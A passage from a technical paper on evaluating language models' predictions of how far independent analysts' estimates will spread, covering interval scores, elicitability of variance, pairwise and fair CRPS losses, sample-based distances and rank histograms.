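An honest interval has its stated coverage only on average over many studies, not in every study. In the earlier example, the estimates scatter with variance 1 around a centre that is itself uncertain with variance 1, so the honest 80% interval extends 1.81 on either side of the expected centre. It contains 93% of the analysts' estimates if the centre falls where the model expected, and 43% if the centre is two units away.

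In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 forecasting questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. They scored the intervals on both coverage and the interval score. No model reached 90% coverage, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. They computed the interval score on logarithms so that questions with large numbers would not dominate. It distinguished some models with similar coverage. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 had 74.6% and 75.3% coverage, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but still contained only 68.0% of the answers. Each question had a single answer, so the results don't test forecasts of disagreement between analysts.

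### The distance from lowest to highest

Many-analysts studies usually describe their results by the lowest and highest estimates, as in "from 0.89 to 2.93". This span is a poor target for a model's report because it depends on how many analysts took part. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, tabulate the expected span of normal samples for meta-analysts who have to work back from published extremes to a standard deviation. In units of the standard deviation, for the sizes of ensemble that matter here:

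| Number of analysts | Expected span, lowest to highest | Expected interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.99 |
| 29 | 4.1 | 1.28 |
| 164 | 5.4 | 1.34 |

The analysts in the three rows are equally diverse, so the span more than doubles only because there are more of them. For normally distributed estimates, it would keep growing without limit as analysts were added. A model that predicted a span of four standard deviations would look far too cautious with 5 analysts and overconfident with 164.

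The interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, levels off at 1.35 standard deviations as the number of analysts grows. It is smaller in small ensembles because the quartiles of five values tend to lie closer together than those of the distribution that produced them. If an evaluator computes the interquartile range of five estimates and penalizes the model by the squared difference between its reported range and this one, the model's best report is 0.99 standard deviations, about a quarter too narrow. If the evaluator instead applies the interval score for a 50% interval to each estimate, the best width is 1.35 standard deviations for any number of analysts.

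The same caution applies to intervals with higher coverage. For five analysts, the best 80% interval in hindsight always runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. It is 2.3 standard deviations wide on average, while the honest interval is 2.56 wide. A model can therefore score worse than the best interval in hindsight without having done anything wrong.

An evaluator interested in extremes can ask the model to predict the distance between the lowest and highest of a fixed number of estimates, such as 29. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, prove that the expected value of this distance for $n$ independent draws has a proper loss if the loss can use all $n$ outcomes. However, the observed distance depends only on the analysts with the lowest and highest estimates, who may well be the two who made mistakes.

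### Why one outcome cannot elicit a variance

A model might report only a standard deviation or a variance. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution *elicitable* if there is a loss function whose expected value is minimised only by reporting that feature. The mean is elicitable because it minimises expected squared error, and the median because it minimises expected absolute error. The variance is not elicitable if the loss compares the report with one outcome at a time.

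Suppose there were a loss whose expected value was always lowest when a model reported the variance of its predictive distribution. If a model gives probability 1 to an analyst reporting 0, its variance is 0, so its best report is 0. The same is true of a model that gives probability 1 to the analyst reporting 10. Now consider a third model that gives each of these two outcomes a probability of one half. Its expected loss for any report is the average of the first two models' expected losses, and both of those are lowest at 0, so its best report is also 0. But the variance of its distribution is 25, so no such loss can exist.

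Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, credit Osband with the general principle that if two distributions share the value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must share it too. The standard deviation violates this principle, so it is not elicitable. Han and colleagues note that no deviation measure is elicitable from a single outcome.

One way round this is to ask for two numbers, the mean and the mean of the squares. Both are elicitable, and subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares gives the variance. Frongillo and Kash use this to show that two reported numbers are enough to elicit the variance. For the third model above, the calculation correctly gives 25.

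### Scoring the spread with pairs of analysts

The other way round it is to give the loss more outcomes. Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, compare the reported variance $r$ with two outcomes at once:

$$\ell(r;y_1,y_2)=\left(r-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2\right)^2.$$

If the two outcomes are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, their difference has mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2$, so half its square has expectation $\sigma^2$. Expected squared error is lowest when the report equals this expectation, so the best report is $\sigma^2$.

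Forecasters rarely have a second outcome for the same case. Frongillo, Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Observation Regression*, note that a bank cannot report several independent losses for the same day, so they study how to pool observations from similar cases. A weather service would have to do the same. An analyst ensemble doesn't need this workaround, because 29 teams supply 406 pairs of estimates for the same dataset and question.

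Averaging the loss over all pairs leads to the ordinary sample variance, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $k-1$. For the estimates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, half the squared difference averages 12.5 over the ten pairs, which equals their sample variance. Evaluators should compare variances even if the model reports a standard deviation, because the standard deviation of a small sample is too low on average. With five normally distributed estimates, its expected value is 0.94 times the true standard deviation, so a model scored by squared error against it would get the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation 6% too low.

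A drawback of the variance is that squaring the differences gives outlying analysts great weight. Han and colleagues give the matching result for absolute differences. If $x$ is the report for half the expected absolute difference between two independent draws, the loss

$$\left(2x-|y_1-y_2|\right)^2$$

has the correct value as its best report. Half the expected absolute difference is also the credit for spread in the CRPS. For the five estimates, the average over pairs of different analysts is 4.0, which makes the best report 2.0. The figure of 3.2 in the CRPS calculation also counted each estimate paired with itself. That is correct for a reported distribution, but as an estimate of how far two analysts differ it is a fifth too small.

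The red-card estimates show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure of spread | All 29 teams | Without the two highest |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 2.04 | 0.82 |
| Variance | 0.205 | 0.031 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Interquartile range | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Two of the 29 teams account for most of the variance and about half of the mean absolute difference, but they barely change the interquartile range. None of these is the single correct measure of spread. A model that predicts broad agreement with a small chance of extreme estimates should report a large variance and a small interquartile range, and an evaluator who asks for only one of them will miss either the agreement or the extremes.

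### What the pairwise loss measures when analysts are correlated

The proof for the pairwise loss assumed independent draws, which analysts' estimates are not when the model is unsure of their centre. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues point out that for dependent pairs the best report is still the expectation of $\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2$, but they are unsure whether this corresponds to anything natural. For analysts it does. If all estimates have the same mean and variance,

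$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12(Y_1-Y_2)^2=\operatorname{Var}(Y_1)-\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2).$$

Each estimate is the study's centre plus the analyst's own deviation. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the centre and leaves the variance of the deviations, which is the spread within one study.

In the example with an uncertain centre, one analyst's estimate has variance 2 and two analysts' estimates have covariance 1. The best report under the pairwise loss is 1, whereas the CRPS and the interval score reward the wider distribution with variance 2. The extreme case is the model that assigned equal probability to "all analysts will find 0" and "all analysts will find 10". Its distribution for one estimate has variance 25, but under both possibilities any two analysts agree, so its best report under the pairwise loss is 0.

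*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding decomposition for neural networks that predict a numerical outcome. For a calibrated network, the predicted variance equals the average variance within a case plus the variance of the centres across cases the network cannot tell apart. The network's predicted covariance between two independent outcomes for the same case equals the second part. If the training data contain only one outcome per case, entered twice, the covariance equals the total variance and the parts cannot be separated. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) likewise lists the need for several independent labels per case as the main limitation of its method.

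Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a test. They train a model to predict pairs of responses, give it one response while it predicts the other, and measure how much it uses the response it was given. One could do the same with analysts' estimates. In the example above, suppose the model predicts a centre of 0 and is then given the first analyst's estimate of 2. Its prediction for the second analyst should move to 1, and the variance of that prediction should fall from 2 to 1.5. If the model were already certain of the true centre, its prediction would not change.

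When a full distribution was scored, recruiting more analysts for one study did little to show whether the model's reported centre was honest. The centre cancels in the pairwise loss, so every additional analyst helps. For independent normal deviations, the sample variance has a standard error of 71% of the true variance with 5 analysts, 27% with 29 and 11% with 164. Five analysts can therefore expose only gross errors in a reported spread.

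The quantity an evaluator should want depends on how a reader will use the answer. A reader who has one team's estimate and wants to know how different another team's would have been needs the spread within the study, as does one who wants to know how much a result depends on analytic choices. A reader who has no estimate yet and wants to predict the first one needs the full distribution or an interval, either of which should include the uncertainty about the centre.

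The drawback of this cancellation is that anything the analysts share cancels along with the centre. If every team uses a software default that moves all their estimates by the same amount, the shift becomes part of the centre and drops out of the pairwise loss. Recruiting teams with different training would make some of that shift show up as disagreement. The loss rewards an honest forecast of how much these particular analysts will disagree, which may be less than the disagreement among all defensible analyses.

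### Confidence intervals are a different quantity

A model asked for "a 95% interval for the effect" will probably give something like a confidence interval, which an evaluator should not score as an interval for the analysts' estimates. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains a similar confusion in meta-analysis, where the confidence interval shows how precisely one has estimated the mean effect but not how much the effects vary. To show that variation, meta-analysts use a prediction interval, which should contain the true effect of a new study in 95% of cases (*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*).

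The difference is large when the estimates come from analysts instead of studies. If 29 independent estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for their mean extends about 0.38 on either side. Only about 30% of the individual estimates would fall inside it, and recruiting more analysts would narrow the interval further even if they disagreed just as much.

A single team's confidence interval is no better a guide to the spread of the analysts' estimates, because its width reflects sampling error under that team's specification. In the red-card study, the interval from 1.20 to 1.21 contains two of the 29 estimates, while the two intervals from about 1.1 to 1.6 contain roughly three quarters of them. When scored as 95% intervals for the analysts' estimates, the narrow interval gets 10.3 and the wide ones get about 4.9, where lower is better. The wide intervals did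 better because sampling error under their specifications happened to be closer in size to the analysts' disagreement.

The centre of a published confidence interval can mislead too. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that researchers who try many strategies and report the one with the nicest result can substantially overestimate an effect. A model that repeats such an interval would be wrong about both the centre and the spread of independent analysts' estimates.

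## Theory and simulation for a list of sample estimates

A language model that answers the same question five times, or carries out five analyses of the data and reports the estimate from each, returns five numbers rather than a distribution. If we score this list the easy way, by putting probability 1/5 on each value and computing the CRPS as before, a model can get a better score by drawing its values from a distribution narrower than its actual predictive distribution.

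### Why an honest sample scores badly

Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, shows the problem with a list of one. Suppose an event, such as the next analyst finding a negative effect, has probability 1/4, and the model may only answer yes or no. The Brier score is then 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A model that always says no has an expected score of 1/4. A model that says yes at random a quarter of the time behaves as the analysts do, but its expected score is worse, at 3/8, because it is wrong whenever its draw differs from the analyst's finding.

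In a longer list, the share of yes answers serves as the forecast probability. If the model says yes with probability $p$ in each of $m$ independent draws, and the event has probability $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}+q(1-q).$$

The first term penalizes dishonesty, and the model can't control the last. The middle term comes from the random variation of the share in a short list, and the model can reduce it by moving $p$ away from one half. For $q$ below one half, the best choice is $p=q-(\tfrac12-q)/(m-1)$, or 0 if that is negative. With $q=1/4$, this gives Ferro's optimal values of 0 for a list of two, 0.17 for a list of four and 0.21 for a list of eight.

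The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so the same distortion applies at each threshold. The best distribution to draw $m$ values from is the model's own, with the outer $1/(2m)$ of its probability cut off at each end. A model that lists two values scores best by drawing them from the middle half of its distribution, and one that lists five by leaving out the lowest and highest 10%. If the model can draw only from normal distributions, Ferro finds that the best standard deviation is 0.38 times the true one for lists of two, 0.63 for lists of four and 0.79 for lists of eight.

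### The standard and the fair CRPS

The repair is a small change to the credit for spread. For a list $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and an outcome $y$, the two versions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{standard:}\quad & \frac1m\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|,\\
\text{fair:}\quad & \frac1m\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|.
\end{aligned}$$

The double sum has $m^2$ terms, but $m$ of them pair a value with itself and are always zero. Dividing by $m^2$ therefore understates how far apart two independent draws typically are, which gives the model too little credit for its spread. Dividing by $m(m-1)$ averages only over pairs of different draws. The same correction raised the average distance between five analysts from 3.2 to 4.0 earlier.

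For the list 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 in the red-card example, the correction lowers the average score over the 29 teams from 0.196 to 0.168.

Ferro calls a score fair if, for lists of independent draws, its expected value is best when the model draws from the same distribution as the outcome. With independent draws, the expected value of the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution behind the list, whatever the list's length. Averaging the score over many analysts does not change this, for the same reason as before.

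The fair CRPS makes it possible to compare models that return lists of different lengths. Suppose the analysts' estimates are normal with standard deviation 1. An honest model that returns five draws has an expected standard CRPS of 0.677. A model that returns 50 draws from a distribution that is too wide, with standard deviation 1.5, gets a better (lower) expected score of 0.609. Under the fair CRPS the honest model does better, with 0.564 against 0.592. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), which describes a machine-learning weather system, uses the fair version for this reason.

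Squared errors need a similar correction. *MUNDO* (2026) presents a system that adds detail in time to coarse weather data. The system trains on two draws at a time, and the paper notes that the squared error of their mean is too high by half the variance of one draw. An evaluator who used the squared error between the mean of a model's two replies and the analysts' mean would also penalize spread in the replies.

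The correction isn't always appropriate. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2015), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, distinguish the distribution that produced a list from the forecast derived from that list. If a reader will see only five replies and treat them as the whole distribution, the standard score correctly measures the quality of that reader's forecast. An evaluator who wants to assess the distribution that produced the replies, or to train the model, needs the fair score. The choice may matter little for ranking two systems. In Ferro's comparison of two seasonal rainfall forecasts, the fair scores were about 5% lower and the order stayed the same.

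### Why the model has to sample

Fairness depends on the model drawing its values at random, but no scoring rule can give the model a reason to draw at random if it is free to submit any list. Given the model's belief about the outcome, every possible list has a definite expected score. The model does best by always submitting a list with the lowest expected score, and a random draw can at most tie with it.

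*Evaluating raw ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score* (Bröcker, 2012) shows which list has the best expected score under the standard CRPS. In a list of $m$ values, the share at or below any threshold $x$ must be a multiple of $1/m$, and the best multiple is the one nearest to the true share $G(x)$. The list should therefore have a value at each point where $G(x)$ passes halfway between two multiples. These points are the quantiles at levels $(j-\tfrac12)/m$, for $j$ from 1 to $m$. For five values, they are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles.

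Such a list of quantiles summarizes the model's predicted distribution well, but an evaluator who treats it as a random sample will misread it. Only 10% of outcomes should fall below the lowest of the five quantiles, compared with 20% between two neighbouring ones, so a rank histogram of such lists would not be flat even if the predicted distributions were correct.

For the fair CRPS, the same kind of calculation gives a different and more troublesome best list, with values at levels $(j-1)/(m-1)$. For five values, these levels are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The outer two values are the lowest and highest estimates possible under the model's distribution, and for a normal distribution these are minus and plus infinity. The table gives expected scores for lists of five when the analysts' estimates are normal with standard deviation 1.

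| How the model makes its list | Standard CRPS | Fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the true distribution | 0.677 | 0.564 |
| Random draws with standard deviation 0.69 | 0.658 | 0.581 |
| Fixed at the 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% quantiles | 0.578 | 0.455 |
| Fixed at the 1, 25, 50, 75 and 99% quantiles | 0.630 | 0.417 |

Of the two random lists, the honest one scores better only under the fair CRPS. Both fixed lists score better than both random lists under either version of the CRPS.

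An evaluator can make a language model's estimates random samples by asking it the same question in separate conversations, so that no reply can depend on another. Training can then change the distribution the replies come from, but it cannot coordinate them. If the model instead writes all five values in one reply, training on the fair CRPS would reward it for always including two extreme values. In that case, it is better to ask explicitly for the five quantiles and use the standard CRPS, which then rewards the model for reporting them honestly.

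### The value that nothing constrains

The fair CRPS has a fault that matters in training even when the draws are independent. If all the listed values but one equal the outcome, the remaining value can be anything without changing the score. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), which presents a machine-learning model of the upper ocean, works through the case of two values. If the outcome lies between them, the score is 0, a perfect score, however far apart they are. With an outcome of 1.31, the lists "1.2 and 1.4" and "0.1 and 15" both score 0. If both values lie on the same side of the outcome, the score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one, so a training step doesn't move the farther one.

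This fault follows from fairness. For yes-or-no events, Ferro proves that a fair score must treat a list with one wrong answer exactly like a list with none. For example, when an event is rare, a list that accurately reflects the model's uncertainty will include a yes now and then, and nearly always the event won't happen. If the score penalized that yes, the model could improve its expected score by never including one.

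Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, therefore trained a weather model on an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the two versions:

$$\text{almost fair}=\alpha\cdot\text{fair}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{standard},\qquad \alpha=0.95.$$

Lang and colleagues were particularly concerned about computers that store numbers with few digits, because listed values and outcomes are then more likely to coincide. The small share of the standard score is enough to penalize needless width. In the example above, "1.2 and 1.4" now scores 0.0025 and "0.1 and 15" scores 0.186. The small share also creates only a slight incentive to report too narrow a spread. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the best standard deviation is 95% of the true one for lists of two and 98% for lists of four, the two lengths they used in training. Under the standard CRPS, it would be 38% and 63%.

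The resulting system outperformed the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and forecast lengths. The centre still uses the almost fair score. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, took it as their baseline and found broadly similar skill when they trained on fair scores for whole weather maps. But the almost fair score doesn't help with a model that can report any values. For a list of two, it is lowest when the model always reports its 1.25% and 98.75% quantiles.

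### When the listed values depend on one another

A list can be random and still break the condition of independence. Suppose again that the analysts' estimates are normal around 0 with standard deviation 1, and that the model returns pairs of the form $x$ and $-x$, with $x$ drawn from the same distribution. Each value on its own is a correct draw, but the two always lie on opposite sides of the centre. They are therefore farther apart on average than independent draws, and the model gets too much credit for spread. The expected fair CRPS is 0.330, compared with 0.564 for independent draws. If the model doubles every value, the expected score falls to 0.188, and it keeps falling towards zero as the pairs get wider.

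Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score*, shows that much milder dependence has the same kind of effect. He starts with simulated weather forecasts that are already calibrated and applies a common correction that rescales each list's mean and the distances of the values from that mean. Every corrected value then depends on the same mean, so the values are no longer independent. For lists of three, choosing the correction that minimizes the expected fair CRPS improves the score from 0.564 to 0.446, but makes the spread 2.45 times what the actual errors justify. The excess is 24% for lists of ten and 2% for lists of a hundred. For lists of two there is no best correction, because widening the spread always improves the expected score.

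The standard CRPS isn't fair here either. Minimizing it keeps the spread in proportion to the errors, but for lists of three it makes the total variance of the values across forecasts 31% too low.

Roberts then trained neural networks on real temperature forecasts from the European weather centre. One network used the other values in a list when it adjusted each value. Trained on lists of nine, it produced forecasts with about 20% too much spread, and with lists of three the spread was 2.8 times the typical error. Scored on lists of nine, its forecasts from the second week onwards appeared clearly better than the uncorrected ones, but scored on lists of a hundred they appeared worse. A second network, which adjusted each value separately, gave almost the same results whether trained on lists of three or nine.

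AI analysts can become dependent in much the same way, for example if they see one another's estimates before submitting their own, or if a coordinating agent tells each of them to try something the others haven't. Such instructions may well produce a more useful set of analyses, but they also make a good fair CRPS uninformative about honesty. Roberts advises against relying on these scores without separately checking that the spread matches the outcomes.

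Running the analyses separately is simpler than adjusting the score for dependence. For yes-or-no answers, Ferro gives a score that is fair if every pair of answers in a list has the same known correlation. Estimating that correlation from the list itself makes the score unfair. For some other forms of dependence, he proves that the only fair scores are trivial ones that ignore the list.

### A score that errs towards too much spread

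With short lists, some scores favour drawing from a wider distribution instead of a narrower one. Siegert and colleagues consider an evaluator who fits a normal distribution with the list's mean and variance and applies the logarithmic score. Five honest draws will sometimes land close together by chance. The fitted distribution is then very narrow, and an outcome even moderately far from it gets a huge penalty. Drawing from a wider distribution reduces this risk.

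Their formula for the expected score implies that, with normal estimates, the best standard deviation is $\sqrt{(m-1)/(m-3)}$ times the true one.

| Values in the list | Best spread, standard CRPS | Best spread, fitted normal with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

An honest spread is 1 in both columns. With three values or fewer, the expected logarithmic score is not finite. Two evaluators who each use a proper score could thus train the same model in opposite directions only because they turned eight numbers into a distribution differently.

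Siegert and colleagues derive a corrected version that is fair if the draws are normal. Without the correction, the length of the list could affect the score more than the quality of the forecast. For European summer temperatures, 29 values taken from past years got a better average score than ten from the European centre's seasonal forecasting system. With the corrected score, the forecasting system did better at every length. The correction is exact only for normal draws, which is a real limitation for analysts' estimates with a few extreme values, as in the red-card study. The correction in the fair CRPS doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

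### Comparing a sample with a sample

One could also directly estimate the distance between the distributions underlying the model's list and the analysts' list. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner, 2022) studies losses that use only random draws from both distributions. Simply computing the squared distance between the two lists doesn't work, because chance variation in the model's list adds to the distance, and the model can reduce it by varying less. If a coin comes up heads 10% of the time, the report with the smallest expected distance is a coin with a lower chance of heads, whatever the number of tosses.

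Subtracting an unbiased estimate of the chance variation solves the problem. For a list of $m$ values from the model and $k$ estimates from analysts, the corrected version of the integrated quadratic distance is

$$\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-y_j|-\frac{1}{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|-\frac{1}{2k(k-1)}\sum_{i,j}|y_i-y_j|.$$

This is the average fair CRPS minus half the mean distance between two analysts' estimates. It can be computed with as few as two draws from each distribution, and its expected value is exactly the distance between the two distributions.

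With two draws from the model and two analysts' estimates, the loss depends only on the gap between the two middle numbers when all four are sorted. If the draws are both below or both above the two estimates, the loss equals that gap. Otherwise it is minus half the gap. For example, draws of 1.2 and 1.4 give a loss of 0.1 against estimates of 1.5 and 1.7, and −0.05 against estimates of 1.1 and 1.3. If all four numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the loss is positive a third of the time and negative, at half the size, the other two thirds, so it averages zero.

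Frongillo and colleagues also establish how many draws a loss needs. Two independent draws can estimate the square of a category's probability without bias, because that square is the chance that both draws fall in the category. In general, a loss on a finite set of outcomes can work with a fixed number of draws only if its expected value is a polynomial in the model's probabilities, and the degree of the polynomial is the number of draws required. One draw from the model is never enough for a strictly proper loss, which agrees with Ferro's result for lists of one. The CRPS needs two draws from the model and one outcome. The logarithmic score isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of draws is enough, but Frongillo and colleagues construct a version that works with a random number of draws.

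Single values of the corrected distance can be negative because it is only right on average. The five-value list for the red-card study gets about −0.02 against the 29 teams, which doesn't mean it is better than a perfect list. An honest model's expected loss can also be above zero. It is 0.234 in the earlier example with a total variance of 2, where the analysts share a centre that the model doesn't know, so their estimates lie closer together than the model's independent draws. No other distribution would have a lower expected loss, since the last term of the formula doesn't involve the model's list.

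With two draws from each side, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting honestly, but the loss is far too noisy to show from a few studies whether it did. If the estimates are normal with standard deviation 1, an honest model's loss varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 0.55, while halving the spread of the draws raises the expected loss by only 0.046. An evaluator would need several hundred such studies to detect the difference. Drawing hundreds of values from the model is easy and removes most of the noise on that side, so precision is then limited by the number of analysts and studies.

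## Rank histograms as a check on the reported range

An average score shows how good a model's reports were but not what was wrong with them, because the same CRPS can come from ranges that are too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. In simple cases, a rank histogram distinguishes these faults.

### Building one from analysts' estimates

The evaluator takes random draws from the model's reported range, sorts them, and finds where each analyst's estimate falls. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, define the rank of an outcome as one plus the number of draws at or below it, which gives the number of its slot. If the five values 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 were random draws for the red-card question, the 29 estimates would fall like this:

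| Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | Above 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

An even split would put 4.8 estimates in each slot. Two estimates, 1.30 and 1.40, each equal a draw, and the definition puts both in the higher slot. Breaking such ties at random is safer when many analysts round their results.

The evaluator then adds up the slots over many studies. Counting the share of each study's analysts in each slot, rather than the number, keeps one study with 164 teams from weighing as much as 33 studies with five teams each. Taking several hundred draws per study also helps, because if all 29 estimates in a study are ranked against the same five draws, one odd draw shifts many ranks at once. With very many draws, the rank becomes the share of the reported range that lies below the estimate, and the evaluator can divide the range into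 as many equally probable slots as seem useful. The calculations below use five slots, so an even split puts 20% in each.

If an honest model reports random draws, an analyst's estimate is equally likely to fall in any slot, however strongly the analysts' estimates are correlated. If the model instead reported the fixed quantiles that score best under the standard CRPS, too few estimates would fall in the outer slots.

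### The usual readings

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, illustrate the standard shapes with outcomes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and with forecasts that are wrong in one respect. For three of their forecasts, the percentages of outcomes in each fifth of the forecast distribution are:

| Forecast | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
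|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 0.5 too high | 36.6 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Standard deviation 0.75 (too narrow) | 26.4 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| Standard deviation 2 (too wide) | 4.6 | 26.0 | 38.8 | 26.0 | 4.6 |

A sloped rank histogram indicates that the model's ranges are biased, a U shape indicates that they are too narrow, and a dome indicates that they are too wide. If the histogram slopes down to the right, the ranges are too high, because too many of the analysts' estimates fall near the bottom of the ranges.

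These readings assume that the model makes the same mistake on every question.

### Flat histograms from bad reports

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* gave the best-known example of wrong forecasts producing a flat histogram, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, put exact numbers on it. A forecaster passes each question at random to one of three students. One centres the forecast half a standard deviation too high, another centres it half a standard deviation too low, and the third centres it correctly but makes it 30% too wide. All three students' forecasts are wrong. But the first two students' histograms slope in opposite directions and add up to a shallow U, the third student's is a dome, and the combined histogram is almost flat. Gneiting and colleagues show that the cumulative distribution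 of the ranks never departs from the uniform one by more than 0.0032.

A case with only errors of spread is just as easy to build. Suppose a model's ranges are centred correctly but have 0.6 times the right standard deviation on half the questions and 1.6 times on the other half. The table compares this model with Hamill's three students and with a model whose ranges always have the right spread but are centred one standard deviation too high on half the questions and one too low on the rest.

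| Reports | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamill's three students | 19.8 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Too narrow or too wide | 19.8 | 19.3 | 21.8 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Too high or too low | 29.8 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 29.8 |

With 100 independent outcomes, chance alone moves each count by about 4 from its expected 20, so the errors in the middle row would be too small to notice. Finer slots would eventually reveal them, because the outermost 5% of the range on each side would hold 8.3% of the estimates. The same errors raise the expected CRPS from 0.564 for an honest report to 0.597.

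The last row shows the other problem Hamill warned about, a U shape caused by conditional bias, which is bias whose direction depends on the question. An evaluator who mistook it for a lack of spread would conclude that the ranges were only about 0.63 times as wide as they should be. The right remedy depends on whether the model could have predicted the direction of its errors, which the histogram does not show. If it could not, its ranges left out uncertainty about the centre and should have been wider. If its estimates were always too high for psychology and too low for economics, it should move the centres.

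Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, found a more extreme case by simulating 100,000 forecasts of 50 values each. In one experiment the forecasts were exaggerated, with outcomes tending to be only about 0.54 times as far from the long-run average as the forecasts' centres. Yet the rank histogram was flat, and the spread of the forecasts matched their typical error, at about 0.84. Under the same settings, multiplying every centre by 0.54 would cut the typical error to about 0.15, and reducing the spread to match would lower the expected CRPS from 0.47 to 0.08. A language model that overstated every large effect could produce the same pattern. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning forecasts on such diagnostics can make the forecasts worse while the histogram improves.

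### Splitting the questions into groups

Errors that cancel out in the pooled histogram show up when the evaluator draws a separate histogram for each kind of question. In the example where half the ranges are too narrow and half are too wide, each outer fifth contains 30.7% of the estimates for the narrow half and 8.9% for the wide half. Bröcker and Bouallègue point out that honest reports should give a flat histogram within every group if the groups depend only on what was known when the forecast was made. In many-analysts studies, the evaluator could group questions by academic field, or by whether the data are experimental or observational.

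Sorting the questions by the same draws used to rank the analysts' estimates can make a perfectly consistent forecast look inconsistent, as Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012) show in *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles*. If five draws happen to be high, the analysts' estimates will tend to rank low among them, so the histogram for questions with high draws slopes even if the forecast is consistent. The evaluator can avoid this by sorting on one set of draws and ranking the estimates among another.

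### Draws that resemble one another

A U shape can also come from how the model produces its list. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated forecasts in which every listed value had the same mean and variance as the outcome. The histogram was flat when the listed values were as strongly correlated with one another as with the outcome, and U-shaped when they were more strongly correlated with one another than with the outcome.

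Suppose a model writes five values in one reply and keeps the later ones close to the first. Each value might be a correct draw on its own, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.5 and the values are uncorrelated with the analysts' estimates, about 27% of the estimates fall below the whole list and another 27% above it, compared with 17% on each side for independent draws. The resulting U shape correctly shows that the list is too bunched, but it doesn't show that the distribution each value is drawn from is too narrow. Asking for each value in a separate conversation removes the ambiguity.

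Marzban and colleagues saw the pattern in real temperature forecasts for 90 American weather stations. Even after they gave the forecasts the same mean and variance as the observations, all 90 histograms were U-shaped. In an earlier version of the work, they had recommended abandoning the rank histogram because of such effects. They withdrew that recommendation after Wilks showed that the histogram still assesses the spread within an ensemble correctly when the values are correlated.

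### Why an honest report looks wrong in a single study

In the earlier example with an uncertain centre, the estimates within a study have variance 1 but the honest report has variance 2. The percentage of estimates in each fifth of this report depends on where the centre turns out to be.

| Centre of the study | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 11.7 | 24.3 | 28.0 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
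| One unit higher | 1.4 | 7.3 | 17.3 | 31.5 | 42.5 |
| Average over all possible centres | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

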